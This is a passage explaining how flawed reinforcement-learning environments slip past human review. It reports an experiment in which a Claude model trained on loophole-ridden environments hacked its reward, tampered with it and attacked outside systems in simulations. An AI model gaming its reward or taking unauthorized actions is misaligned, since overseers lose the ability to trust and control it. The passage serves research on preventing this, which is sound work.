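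Under the new process, human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and other flaws went undetected. Even a good review can let more flawed environments through as the number of environments grows. If 10 percent of environments are flawed and reviewers catch 95 percent of those, 5 flawed environments get through for every 1,000 the company adds. Adding 10,000 would let through 50, and a habit learned in one of them could carry over to the rest.

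To see what might happen without this work, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 of its own environments with known loopholes. In simulations, the model then attacked outside computer systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, it made no unauthorized attacks. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large amounts of reinforcement learning. They recommend searching environments for loopholes, monitoring training, and adding methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the harm from exploits that still get through.
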